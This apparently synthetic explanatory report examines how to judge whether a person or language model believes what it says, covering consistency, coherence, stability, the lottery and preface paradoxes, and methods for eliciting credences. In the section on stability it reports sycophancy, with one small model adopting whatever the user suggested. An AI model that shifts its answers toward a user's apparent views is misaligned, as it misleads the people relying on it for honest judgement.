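# Logical consistency and stability of answers: how to judge whether a person or a language model believes what it says

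## What it means for an agent to be consistent

In logic, a set of beliefs is consistent if all of them could be true together. In everyday speech, a consistent person is also one who gives the same answer whenever a question comes up. Researchers who study language models use the word in both senses. A person or a model can be consistent in either sense without the other, so anyone judging whether an agent believes what it says has to check them separately.

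### Four agents and three questions

Suppose an examiner holds many separate conversations with each of four agents, and no agent remembers earlier conversations. In each conversation, the examiner asks the same three yes-or-no questions about Ann, Bob and Cat, who all have different heights. Is Ann taller than Bob? Is Bob taller than Cat? Is Cat taller than Ann?

- The *fixed agent* has one ordering in mind (Ann, then Bob, then Cat) and answers yes, yes, no every time.
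- The *yes-sayer* answers yes to all three questions, every time.
- The *shuffler* picks one of the six possible orderings at random when a session starts and answers all three questions from it.
- The *coin-flipper* tosses a fair coin for each answer.

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat have different heights, and an agent is asked whether Ann is taller than Bob, whether Bob is taller than Cat, and whether Cat is taller than Ann. There are eight possible patterns of yes-or-no answers, and six of them each match one ordering of the three people. Answering yes to all three is contradictory, because if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cat, then Cat can't be taller than Ann. Answering no to all three is contradictory for the same reason, with each comparison reversed. An agent that always says yes therefore contradicts itself in every session, while one that answers by flipping a coin does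 so in a quarter of its sessions on average.

| | Same answers in every session | Answers change between sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers within a session can all be true | Fixed agent | Shuffler |
| Answers within a session can conflict | Yes-sayer (always) | Coin-flipper (one session in four) |

An examiner who saw only one session with the coin-flipper would find nothing wrong with its answers three times in four. The shuffler is harder to classify because its answers always fit together within a session, but across sessions it says that Ann is taller than Bob half the time, as often as the coin-flipper does.

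If the examiner opens a new session for every question, the shuffler draws a new ordering each time. Its three answers are then as independent as three coin tosses, and a quarter of the sets of three are contradictory. The examiner could not distinguish the shuffler from the coin-flipper this way, even with unlimited data. Whether an agent looks logically consistent therefore depends partly on whether its answers came from the same session.

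### Beliefs and credences

A *belief* here is a proposition that the agent treats as true without qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the standard test for consistency: a set of propositions is consistent if all of them are true in some possible world. A possible world only has to settle the matter under discussion, so for the three heights there are six worlds, one per ordering. An agent is *logically consistent* if its beliefs pass this test. An agent that suspends judgement, answering "I don't know" to all three questions, has no beliefs about who is taller and so none that conflict.

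Belief also comes in degrees. A *credence* is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. It differs from a belief about chances: Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, point out that believing with credence 0.99 that Paris is in France is not the same as believing that there is a 99 percent chance of it. Credences have their own standard of fit, *probabilistic coherence*, which means obeying the axioms of probability. For a finite list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* states the axioms as follows:

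- no possibility has a credence below 0;
- the credences in all the possibilities add up to 1;
- the credence in a proposition is the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

In the heights example, one or two of the statements "Ann is taller than Bob", "Bob is taller than Cat" and "Cat is taller than Ann" are true in each of the six orderings. For an agent's credences in the three statements to be coherent, they must therefore add up to between 1 and 2. Credences of 0.6 in each statement add up to 1.8 and are coherent, but credences of 0.7 in each add up to 2.1, so no way of spreading credence over the six orderings produces them.

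The coherent agent in this example leans towards yes on all three questions. If it turned each leaning into a full belief, it would hold the same contradictory beliefs as the yes-sayer. So coherent credences don't guarantee consistent beliefs without a further rule for turning credences into beliefs.

*Stability* is a separate property. An agent is stable if it gives the same answer across repeated sessions, rewordings of the question and irrelevant changes of context. An agent can be stable but incoherent, for example if it reports 0.7 for all three statements in every session. It can also be coherent on each day but unstable, if it reports 0.5 for each statement on Monday and 0.6 on Tuesday without having learned anything in between.

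A consistent agent can still be wrong. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150 percent. The forecast is absurd but coherent. (A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own credences, that loses the agent money whatever happens.) Stability doesn't guarantee truth either. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes three language models that selected genes from experimental data by a statistical threshold. Their selections were nearly identical on every repetition, but some had no gene in common with those from a standard statistical analysis.

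### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the model as a conditional probability distribution,

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n),$$

where $w_1 \ldots w_n$ is the text so far, called the *context*, and $w_{n+1}$ is the next token. Software around the model draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The *prompt* is the text that the model receives before it starts to answer.

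Drawing tokens at random is called *sampling*, and developers use it to make the output more varied. A setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness there is. In effect, a temperature of $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that after the question about Ann and Bob, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. A *run* is one answer drawn in a fresh session. At temperature 1, the model answers yes in 70 percent of runs, and two runs agree 58 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, it answers yes in about 84 percent of runs. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the model always answers yes.

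The model stays the same when its settings change, so a figure for stability describes the model together with its settings and means little without them. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in their research review *Consistency in Language Models*, warn that a high temperature can inflate inconsistency by making the model produce tokens it would not normally produce. Temperature 0 has the opposite drawback, since it hides the 30 percent probability of "no".

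*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that some variation remains even at temperature 0. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) attributes this to the hardware and software that run the model, because massively parallel processors and low-precision arithmetic introduce tiny numerical differences. When two tokens are almost tied, such a difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates every later token from a different context.

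The 0.7 in this example is the probability that the next word in the text is "yes". It isn't yet a credence about Ann's height. Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from the word's probability to a credence, but that step requires an argument.

A plain language model has no memory between sessions. Within a session, the earlier questions and answers are part of the context, so the model can fit a new answer to them. In a fresh session they are gone. (Some products add a memory feature, which a tester has to switch off.)

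A chatbot can give answers that are consistent with one another without having settled on what they describe. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a user playing twenty questions with a chatbot, which is supposed to think of an object and answer yes-or-no questions about it. The chatbot doesn't choose an object at the start. It generates each answer to fit the previous ones, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits. A person who had thought of an object at the start would name the same one each time. Shanahan and colleagues add that a chatbot could avoid the problem by recording its choice in notes hidden from the user.

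*Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) uses the same game as a test. A model loses as soon as one of its answers contradicts the earlier ones, so a model that never chose a word could still pass.

There is also evidence of something like shuffling in models' choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven models choose between pairs of items in four tasks, two about facts and two about jokes and moral dilemmas. Many of the choices were circular. In one dilemma, about whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. Random noise around a single ordering could not explain these circles. A mixture of several orderings, each free of circles, often predicted the models' choices better, but for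 Google's Gemma 4 31B a single ordering was enough in three of the four tasks. Chawla and colleagues offer the mixture only as a description of the models' behaviour and make no claim about the mechanism inside them.

The Marquis de Condorcet described the arithmetic behind this in the eighteenth century as a paradox of voting. Suppose a shuffler uses only three orderings, each a third of the time: Ann–Bob–Cat, Bob–Cat–Ann and Cat–Ann–Bob, from tallest to shortest. It will say that Ann is taller than Bob in two sessions out of three, that Bob is taller than Cat in two out of three, and that Cat is taller than Ann in two out of three. An examiner who records only the most common answer to each question will write down "yes" for all three, which makes the shuffler look like the yes-sayer even though it never contradicted itself within a session.

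### Stable across what?

The simplest check on stability is to repeat the same prompt in fresh sessions. A second is to reword the question without changing its meaning, and a third is to add context that should not affect the answer. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answers towards what the user seems to think, as a failure of the third check.

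A model can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tested three small models, each of which gave the same answer to a repeated question more than 99 percent of the time. It then gave the models feedback in three different phrasings and checked whether all three phrasings moved the answer in the same direction. When the feedback suggested the correct answer, they did so for 7.8 percent of questions with Gemma3-4B, 59.8 percent with Qwen3-4B, and 100 percent with SmolLM3-3B. SmolLM3-3B apparently adopted whatever the user suggested, which made it stable across rewordings but in an undesirable way.

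In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, always using the most probable token so that random sampling couldn't change the answers. Average accuracy typically moved by 5 percentage points or less, because gains and losses on individual questions largely cancelled out. But in the worst case, 47 percent of the sets of equivalent questions received conflicting answers.

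Irrelevant context can also make answers less consistent with each other. When Andrews and Sarkar asked models for probabilities about stock returns, adding details unrelated to the returns could raise incoherence tenfold.

An agent may change its answer for reasons that aren't faults. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives two: the question may be ambiguous, or the agent may be indifferent between the options. The paper cites an experiment in which models had to choose which country's citizens to save, and their choices varied. When another team added a neutral option, GPT-4o took it in every comparison. Much of the earlier variation may have come from forcing a model with no preference to choose.

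### Words with more than one meaning

Novikova and colleagues found no agreed definition of consistency in the research they reviewed, and some authors did not define it. Most of the confusion comes from three terms.

"Probabilistic consistency" can mean that a model's randomly sampled answers mostly agree, or that its credences obey the axioms of probability. Andrews and Sarkar use it in the second sense. In this report it has only the first sense, for which we usually say "stability", and we call credences that obey the axioms *coherent*.

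"Self-consistency" has several meanings. It is best known as a method of improving answers, in which a program runs a model many times and keeps the most common answer. *Self-Consistency & Contradiction*, a short survey of the literature, warns that success with this method doesn't show that the underlying model's answers agree with each other. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), self-consistency is the share of pairs of runs that give the same output. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) reports a use in which it means reasoning without self-contradiction, and Pres and colleagues extend it to any required relation between a model's answers to related inputs. This report uses *majority voting* for the method, *stability* for agreement between runs and *logical consistency* for freedom from contradiction.

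"Incoherence" sometimes means a breach of the probability axioms, as it does for Andrews and Sarkar, and sometimes means variation between answers. Graham and colleagues call a model incoherent when no single agent could sincerely stand behind its answers to one question over 20 runs. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) defines "error-incoherence" as the share of a model's error that comes from variance between runs. Here, "incoherence" alone means a conflict between answers to different questions, while "error-incoherence" refers to instability between runs.

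The choice of word can reverse the verdict on an agent. Graham and colleagues score each question separately, so the yes-sayer would get a perfect score and the shuffler would do as badly as the coin-flipper.

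## Which kinds of consistency rationality requires

A contradiction in an agent's answers is not always a fault. Philosophers have described sensible people whose beliefs can't all be true, and they disagree about whether such people should change their minds. Anyone testing an agent should first choose a standard of consistency, because the same answers can meet one and fail another.

### The case for consistent beliefs

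Fitelson notes in *Round Table on Coherence (Part I)* that the traditional requirement on full beliefs is logical consistency. The main argument for it is that if an agent's beliefs can't all be true together, at least one of them is false, and the agent could in principle discover this just by thinking.

The requirement to be consistent also seems to explain why a valid argument can give someone a reason to change their mind. Someone who believes that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human has to accept that Socrates is mortal or give up one of the premises. If it were rational to keep the premises and deny the conclusion, the argument would give them no reason to do either.

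Defenders of consistency usually add *closure*, the requirement that an agent believe whatever follows from its beliefs taken together. For example, if it believes p and q separately, it should also believe "p and q". Consistency and closure together make up *deductive cogency*. A cogent agent in effect rules out some possible worlds, leaves at least one open, and believes exactly what is true in all the open ones.

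### The lottery and the preface

Henry Kyburg published the lottery paradox in 1961. It starts from the *Lockean thesis*, the natural idea that to believe something is to have a credence in it at or above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.99 and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win. An agent that knows this has a credence of 0.999 that ticket 1 will lose, so it believes that ticket 1 will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. But the agent is also certain that some ticket will win, and these 1,001 beliefs can't all be true.

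The agent's credences are coherent. Its credence that the first ten tickets will all lose is 0.99, which is just enough for belief. For the first eleven it is 0.989, so the agent believes of each of the eleven tickets that it will lose but doesn't believe that they all will. A higher threshold doesn't help, because a bigger lottery brings the problem back. With a threshold of 0.9999, 10,000 tickets are enough.

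*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes a similar conflict in ordinary life. An author believes every statement in her new book. Readers found mistakes in her earlier books, so she writes in the preface that this one must contain some too. She seems entirely reasonable, yet her beliefs cannot all be true.

Suppose the book makes 100 independent claims and the author has a credence of 0.97 in each. The probability that they are all true is $0.97^{100}$, or about 0.05, and she should expect about three errors. If her threshold for belief is 0.95, she believes each claim and also believes that at least one is false, because her credence in that is just over 0.95.

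David Christensen develops the case in *Putting Logic in its Place* (2004; reviewed in Talbott 2005). He imagines a historian who thinks that two colleagues check details more carefully than he does, and who expects reviewers to find errors in their new books. If the historian had to believe everything that follows from the claims in his own new book, he would have to believe that his book alone has no errors. Christensen then adds a large cash prize for any history book that survives a year without a proven mistake. The historian would have to believe that he will win the prize, so it would make no sense for him to accept a good deal on a used car when he could soon afford his dream car.

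### Changing the rule for belief

One response is to reject the Lockean thesis. If belief required a credence of 1, an agent with coherent credences would always be cogent. But people believe many things that they would refuse to bet on at extreme odds. In an example from the philosopher Roorda, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can believe that Millard Fillmore was the 13th US president and still sensibly refuse a bet that pays a dollar if he was and costs a million if he wasn't. A credence of 1 would also be permanent, since the standard rule for learning from evidence can never lower it.

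Other philosophers keep a threshold below 1 and add exceptions. Igor Douven proposed that high credence is enough for belief unless the proposition belongs to a set whose members undermine each other, so that each is probable by itself but improbable given the rest. This excludes the lottery beliefs, because if 999 tickets lose, the last one must win. But it also excludes nearly every other belief, as Kevin Korb had shown for rules of this kind. Suppose someone is confident, but not certain, that Vienna is larger than Budapest. For each ticket, there is a statement "either Vienna is not larger than Budapest or this ticket will lose". Each of these statements is highly probable, but together they imply that Vienna is not larger, because some ticket has to win. The belief about Vienna therefore belongs to an undermining set, and so does any other uncertain belief.

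Lara Buchak argues that no rule about credences alone can determine when to believe something, because the kind of evidence also matters. Suppose a bus hit your parked car. If you know only that the blue company runs 90 percent of the buses in the area, your credence that the bus was blue should be 0.9, but it seems wrong to believe it outright. If instead a witness who is right 90 percent of the time reports that the bus was blue, belief seems reasonable at the same credence. On this view, nobody should believe that a lottery ticket will lose. The view doesn't help with the preface paradox, since the author may have good, non-statistical evidence for every claim in the book.

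### Living with inconsistent beliefs

Kyburg's own response was to give up closure under conjunction. A good reason to do so is that uncertainty accumulates. Easwaran (2015) points out in *Dr. Truthlove* that a credence of 0.99 in each of two claims guarantees a credence of only 0.98 in both, and with 100 claims it guarantees nothing. Makinson (2012) accordingly treats conjunction as a "lossy" rule in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*.

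An agent that drops closure can have inconsistent beliefs without believing an outright contradiction. Christensen thinks this is acceptable as long as the agent's credences are coherent. He can still explain why arguments have force, because an agent should be at least as confident of a valid argument's conclusion as it is that all the premises are true. This constraint is usually strong with two premises but may be very weak with 100 uncertain ones.

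Easwaran reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that agents have credences. Suppose an agent cares only about believing truths and avoiding falsehoods. It gains R points for each true belief and loses W points for each false one, where W is larger than R. In a race between three horses with one winner, an agent who believes of each horse that it will lose is always right twice and wrong once, for a score of 2R − W. If W is less than 2R, this is better than having no beliefs about who will lose. Easwaran proves that in this case no other set of beliefs does at least as well in every outcome and better in some.

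The same scoring explains where a threshold for belief could come from. If the probability of a proposition is $c$, believing it has an expected score of $Rc - W(1-c)$, which is positive when

$$c > \frac{W}{R+W}.$$

A threshold of 0.95 corresponds to an agent for whom an error is 19 times as bad as a true belief is good. The writer who made the 100 claims can expect 97 to be true and 3 to be false, so her expected score is 97R − (3 × 19R), or 40R, where R is the value of a true belief. If she dropped the claims for the sake of consistency, her score would be zero.

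However, believing both p and its negation always scores R − W, which is a loss. Inconsistency is therefore never worth it for a pair of beliefs, and a short calculation extends the point to other small sets. Take $n$ beliefs that can't all be true. Since at least one of them is false in every possible world, the agent's credences in their negations must add up to at least 1. If each belief has a credence of at least $t$, each negation has at most $1-t$, and so

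$$n \geq \frac{1}{1-t}.$$

A contradiction requires at least 20 beliefs if the threshold for belief is 0.95, and at least 100 if it is 0.99. The lottery and preface paradoxes therefore don't justify an agent's contradicting itself in two or three confident answers.

Some philosophers still find the larger contradictions unacceptable. *The Paradox of the Preface* ends by suggesting that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the whole set isn't, so she must change something, though Makinson doesn't say what. By 2012 he accepted that inconsistent beliefs can be rational and was looking for criteria for when to keep them. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991) argues that a person can rationally have inconsistent beliefs unless they know that the beliefs are inconsistent. That rules out the author's position but doesn't settle which of her well-supported claims she should drop. For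 a large body of uncertain beliefs, coherent credences look like the better standard.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb has a way of keeping deductive cogency. In his theory, a belief is a credence that stays high as evidence comes in. (He calls this stability, but it's different from giving the same answer in every run.) An agent believes A exactly when

$$P(A \mid B) > s$$

for every B that the agent doesn't disbelieve, where $s$ is at least ½. When there are finitely many possibilities and $s$ is ½, this amounts to a simple test. Each possibility that the agent leaves open has to be more probable than all the ones it rules out put together.

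In the lottery, an agent that follows Leitgeb can't believe that ticket 1 will lose, because it might learn that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2, and its credence would then drop to ½. But if it considers only two possibilities, that ticket 1 wins and that some other ticket wins, it can believe that ticket 1 will lose. What the agent may believe depends on how finely it divides up the possibilities, so a question that mentions every ticket could get a different answer from one that mentions only the first.

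The theory has a harsher result for the author if she treats every combination of true and false claims as a separate possibility: she can't believe any single claim in her book. To believe claim 1, she must rule out every combination in which it is false, and these have a total probability of 0.03. Each combination she leaves open would then need a probability above 0.03. Only the combination in which all 100 claims are true is that probable, at about 0.05. But if she left only that one open, she would be ruling out the other 95 percent, so it would need a probability above 0.95.

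Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly proposed a less sceptical rule, which compares possibilities one by one. An agent rules out a possibility if another is more probable by more than a chosen factor, say 1,000. It never rules out the most probable possibility, so its beliefs are always consistent. But the rule gives odd results for the author, whichever cut-off she uses. The combination with no errors is about 32 times as probable as any combination with exactly one. If the cut-off is 30, she has to believe that her book is free of errors, although her credence in that is only 0.05. If it is 40, she can't rule out an error in any particular claim, so she again believes none of them.

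### What limited agents can manage

No real agent can be fully coherent. A coherent agent has a credence of 1 in every logical truth. If p entails q, it is at least as confident of q as of p, however long the proof. Philosophers call this ability to see every logical consequence *logical omniscience*. Talbott gives the example of the trillionth digit of pi, which is 2. A coherent agent who knows the definition of pi would have to be certain of that digit without looking it up or computing it. A sensible person who hasn't checked will have a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten possible digits.

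Talbott argues against Christensen that, just as Christensen's historian should doubt that his book is free of errors, a psychologist who knows how badly people handle probabilities should doubt that their own credences are coherent. The same holds in mathematics. After a colleague found a mistake in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles produced a new one. He would have been irrational to be immediately as confident in the theorem as in the premises, because the new proof might also have contained a mistake.

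Checking for consistency is hard as well. A truth table for 100 independent statements has $2^{100}$ rows, and a computer that checked a billion rows per second would take about 40 trillion years to finish. Shortcuts exist for many cases, but an agent can't compare each of its beliefs with all the others. Its beliefs may also be fragmented, so that it uses some in one situation and others in another.

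Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argues that to have beliefs at all, a creature must draw some of the appropriate inferences and remove some of its inconsistencies, but not all of them. Gilbert Harman argues in *Change in View* (1986) that someone who discovers an inconsistency and sees no good way to repair it may do best to keep the beliefs and avoid drawing conclusions from the conflict. Kukla (2022), in *Criteria of Rationality and the Problem of Logical Sloth*, argues that a duty to remove incoherence once somebody points it out is too weak by itself, since it gives no grounds for criticising an agent that refuses to look for incoherence.

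Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled thoughts* that rationality comes in degrees and that limited thinkers should try to get closer to the ideal. According to Konek's summary in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, her main result is that any incoherent credences can be moved towards coherence in a way that is certain to increase accuracy and reduce exposure to sure losses from bets.

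Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't. One measure of its inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth, which counts as 1 for the true statement and 0 for the false one. The total is 0.52 whether or not it rains. It falls to 0.505 if the agent lowers both credences to 0.55, and to 0.5 if it lowers both to 0.5. The agent would also pay 1.20 for a pair of bets, one on rain and one on no rain, that together return 1. Lowering both credences to 0.55 reduces this sure loss from 0.20 to 0.10, and lowering them to 0.5 eliminates it.

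Not every move towards coherence is an improvement. The agent could also become coherent by switching to 0.1 for rain and 0.9 for no rain, but if it then rained, its inaccuracy would be 1.62. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* adds that limited agents sometimes have to choose between coherence and accuracy. A buyer might compare cars by price and look at safety only when the prices are within $1,000 of each other. Car A costs $19,000 and has four safety stars, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. The buyer picks A over B and B over C, but C over A. Always taking the cheapest car would prevent such circular preferences, but the buyer would often end up with a worse car. Similar shortcuts for judging which of two cities is larger can also produce circular judgements.

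Talbott sketches a standard for limited agents that covers only short and simple consequences, which seems about right for a test. An agent that both affirms and denies p, or confidently answers yes to all three questions about Ann, Bob and Cat, has missed something easy to see, whereas one that fails to see what follows from a long proof is merely ignorant.

### Whether answers have to stay the same

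Stability is harder to defend as a requirement. Niko Kolodny, whose view Daoust describes, denies that there is any reason to be consistent for its own sake. He holds that beliefs should instead be likely to be true on the evidence. Evidence that makes p likely makes its negation unlikely, so an agent that follows its evidence won't believe both. A similar argument works for stability. If the evidence supports one answer, an agent that follows it will give that answer every time, and an agent whose answers vary must be wrong in some of its runs.

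An answer should change when the evidence changes or when new wording changes the meaning of the question. Assigning a role can also change the meaning. If a user asks a model to answer as a medieval astronomer, the model should say that the sun goes round the earth, because the question is now about what the astronomer would say.

If an agent accepts a statement and rejects a rewording with the same meaning in the same session, it believes a proposition and its negation, a conflict that even Easwaran's scoring excludes. The only excuse is that the agent doesn't realise the two statements are equivalent. If the answers come from separate sessions, the agent may not have contradicted itself at any one time, but one of the answers is still wrong, and no difference in the evidence explains why they differ.

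Sometimes the evidence permits more than one response. In Easwaran's scoring, believing and not believing have the same expected score when the probability is exactly at the threshold, so an agent could decide by tossing a coin without lowering its expected score. Away from the threshold, randomising does lower it. An agent with a credence of 0.7 that Ann is taller than Bob expects to be right 70 percent of the time if it always answers yes, but only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) if it randomly answers yes in 70 percent of runs. An examiner can learn something about the agent's uncertainty from the random answers, but the agent could report 0.7 instead.

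Variation in answers may also be a side effect of a good strategy. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* describes agents that switch between several rules of thumb because no single rule works well everywhere. Having more rules tends to make an agent more accurate, but also makes it more likely to solve the same problem in two ways and get two answers. So an unstable answer is a reason to look for an error, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent is irrational.

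### From consistent runs to contradictory majorities

An agent like the shuffler can vary its answers between runs and still be consistent within each run. If such an agent answers every question on the same list of yes-or-no questions in each run, and never contradicts itself within a run, then the share of runs in which it accepts each proposition obeys the axioms of probability.

To prove this, pick a possible world for each run in which all of that run's answers are correct. There must be one, because the answers are consistent. Let $m(w)$ be the share of runs that get world $w$. None of these shares is negative, and they add up to 1. In each run, the agent accepts p exactly when p is true in that run's world. The share of runs in which it accepts p is therefore

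$$f(p) = \sum_{w \,:\, p \text{ is true in } w} m(w),$$

which is how a coherent agent's credence in p relates to its credences in the possibilities. So if the frequencies are the agent's credences, those credences are coherent.

The proof fails if the agent can skip questions. Suppose it says yes to p and skips "not p" in one run, then skips p and says yes to "not p" in another. Among the questions it answered, the frequency of yes is 1 for both statements.

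Coherent frequencies also don't guarantee that every run is consistent. The coin-flipper says yes half the time to each of the three questions about Ann, Bob and Cat, and these frequencies are coherent although some of its runs are contradictory. Incoherent frequencies, however, do show that some runs are contradictory. A consistent run contains at most two yeses, so if each statement has a frequency of 0.7, for a total of 2.1, at least 10 percent of the runs must contain three.

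Even with coherent frequencies, the majority answers can conflict, as they did for the shuffler with three orderings. Here are three runs in which an agent judges p, q, and "p and q":

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | true | true | true |
| Run 2 | true | false | false |
| Run 3 | false | true | false |
| Share of runs that accept it | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Majority answer | true | true | false |

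Every run is consistent, and the frequencies are coherent. But the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q".

A court with three judges can reach inconsistent conclusions even if each judge is consistent. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of the judges may find that the contract was valid, and a majority that the defendant broke it, while only one judge believes both and so finds the defendant liable. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method can turn every possible combination of consistent judgments into a complete and consistent verdict if it gives each judge the same weight and applies the same rule to every proposition.

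If the examiner requires a larger majority, the same problem arises with a longer list of questions. An agent might know that exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets will win and name a different winner in each of 1,000 runs. Each run is consistent. But for every ticket, the agent answers in 999 of the runs that it will lose, and in all 1,000 the agent answers that some ticket will win. An examiner who records only the answers that appear in at least 99 percent of runs will attribute to the agent the contradictory beliefs from Kyburg's paradox, although the agent never gave them together. The examiner has to check each run for contradictions before combining the answers.

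## Deciding what counts as the agent's belief

An examiner has to identify an agent's beliefs before checking whether they fit together. For a language model, there are at least five kinds of evidence: the probability it assigns to the word "yes", the number it states when asked for a probability, how often it says yes over many runs, the bets it takes, and its internal activity. These can indicate different credences, so an apparent conflict between beliefs may come from how they were elicited.

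### Five ways to elicit a credence

The coherent agent in the earlier example has a credence of 0.6 in each of the three statements about Ann, Bob and Cat. These credences add up to 1.8, which is below the limit of 2.

An examiner with access to *token probabilities* can ask for a single letter, T for true or F for false, and calculate

$$\text{credence} = \frac{P(\text{T})}{P(\text{T}) + P(\text{F})}.$$

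This assumes that the probability of the letter matches the model's confidence in the statement. A model that has learned to give the likelier answer every time might give T a probability of 0.95 when its credence is only 0.6. The three figures would then add up to 2.85, and a coherent agent would look badly incoherent. The formula can also hide incoherence. To test whether the model's credences in p and "not p" fit together, an examiner has to ask about "not p" separately. The shares of T and F always add up to 1, so taking the share of F as the credence in "not p" would make the two fit whatever the model believes.

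A *stated number* is easier to get because any chatbot can give one. This method assumes that the model can report its own uncertainty and means the same thing by a number as the examiner does. If the agent says 0.7 whenever it finds something fairly likely, its stated credences in three such claims add up to 2.1, even if only one of them can be true. But a model that has just said 0.7 for p can get 0.3 for "not p" by subtraction, so asking both questions in one session can make it look more coherent than it is.

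The third method counts *answer frequencies*. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) drew 100 answers to each question at temperature 1 and had a second model count how many agreed with the answer at temperature 0. This treats variation between runs as a sign of uncertainty. But if an agent always gives the answer it finds more likely, it will say yes to all three questions about Ann, Bob and Cat in every run, and the frequencies will add up to 3. Frequencies can also hide contradictions within sessions, as the coin-flipper's do.

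Frequencies and token probabilities also differ when a model reasons before it answers. The reasoning has often determined the answer before the model reaches the final word, so the token probability applies only to that one line of reasoning.

Economists and decision theorists traditionally infer credences from *choices*. Someone who would rather have a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true presumably finds P more likely. An examiner can also pay for forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a rule under which a forecast of $x$ earns $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ if it doesn't. A person with credence $c$ then expects to earn

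$$1 - c(1-x)^2 - (1-c)x^2,$$

which is highest when $x = c$, so honesty pays best. But a model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would care about money if it could.

To infer a credence from a bet, the examiner has to assume something about what the agent wants. An agent that dislikes risk might pay at most 0.40 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, and at most 0.40 for a bet that returns 1 if it doesn't, although its credence in each outcome is 0.5. Treating these prices as its credences would give a total of 0.8 instead of 1. An agent that refuses every bet can't lose money to a Dutch book, even if its credences are incoherent.

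Finally, researchers can look at a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They run the model on statements they know to be true or false, and train a small separate program, called a *probe*, to tell the two groups apart by their activations. The method assumes that the probe has found how the model represents truth, but it may have found something that only correlated with truth in the training statements. Herrmann and Levinstein tested the kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements without negations, such as "Penguins can fly". When they added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. A probe like that can make a model seem to believe both a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues trained their probes to give coherent readings, so coherent readings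 from those probes are poor evidence that the model itself is coherent.

The method used to measure a model's confidence can reverse a result. In one experiment, Pal and colleagues challenged models' answers and checked whether the models stuck to confident answers more often than to unsure ones. They scored this from +1 (the more confident the answer, the more likely the model was to stick to it) to −1 (the reverse). On a set of factual questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 when they measured confidence by token probabilities and +0.64 when they measured it by answer frequencies.

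### Credences that don't fit the updates or the bets

Pal and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Small, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their first experiment used 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. For each patient, they randomly split the measurements, such as age, weight and blood glucose, into two groups, X and E. The model received X and estimated the probability that the patient had diabetes (D). It then received E in the same conversation and estimated that probability again. It also estimated how likely E was, both if the patient had diabetes and if the patient didn't.

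These estimates determine what the new probability should be. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

$$\frac{P(D \mid X, E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid X, E)} = \frac{P(D \mid X)}{P(\text{not } D \mid X)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D, X)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D, X)}.$$

If the first probability is 0.4, the odds are 2 to 3. If E is 2.25 times as likely with diabetes as without it, the odds rise to 3 to 2, and the new probability should be 0.6.

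The average squared difference between the models' new probabilities and those that Bayes' rule implied was 0.06 for Llama, which did best, and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the others. Taking square roots gives a rough typical gap of about 0.24 for Llama and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did worst. For every model except GPT-4o, the probabilities predicted the diagnosis less well when the model had all the measurements than when it had only some.

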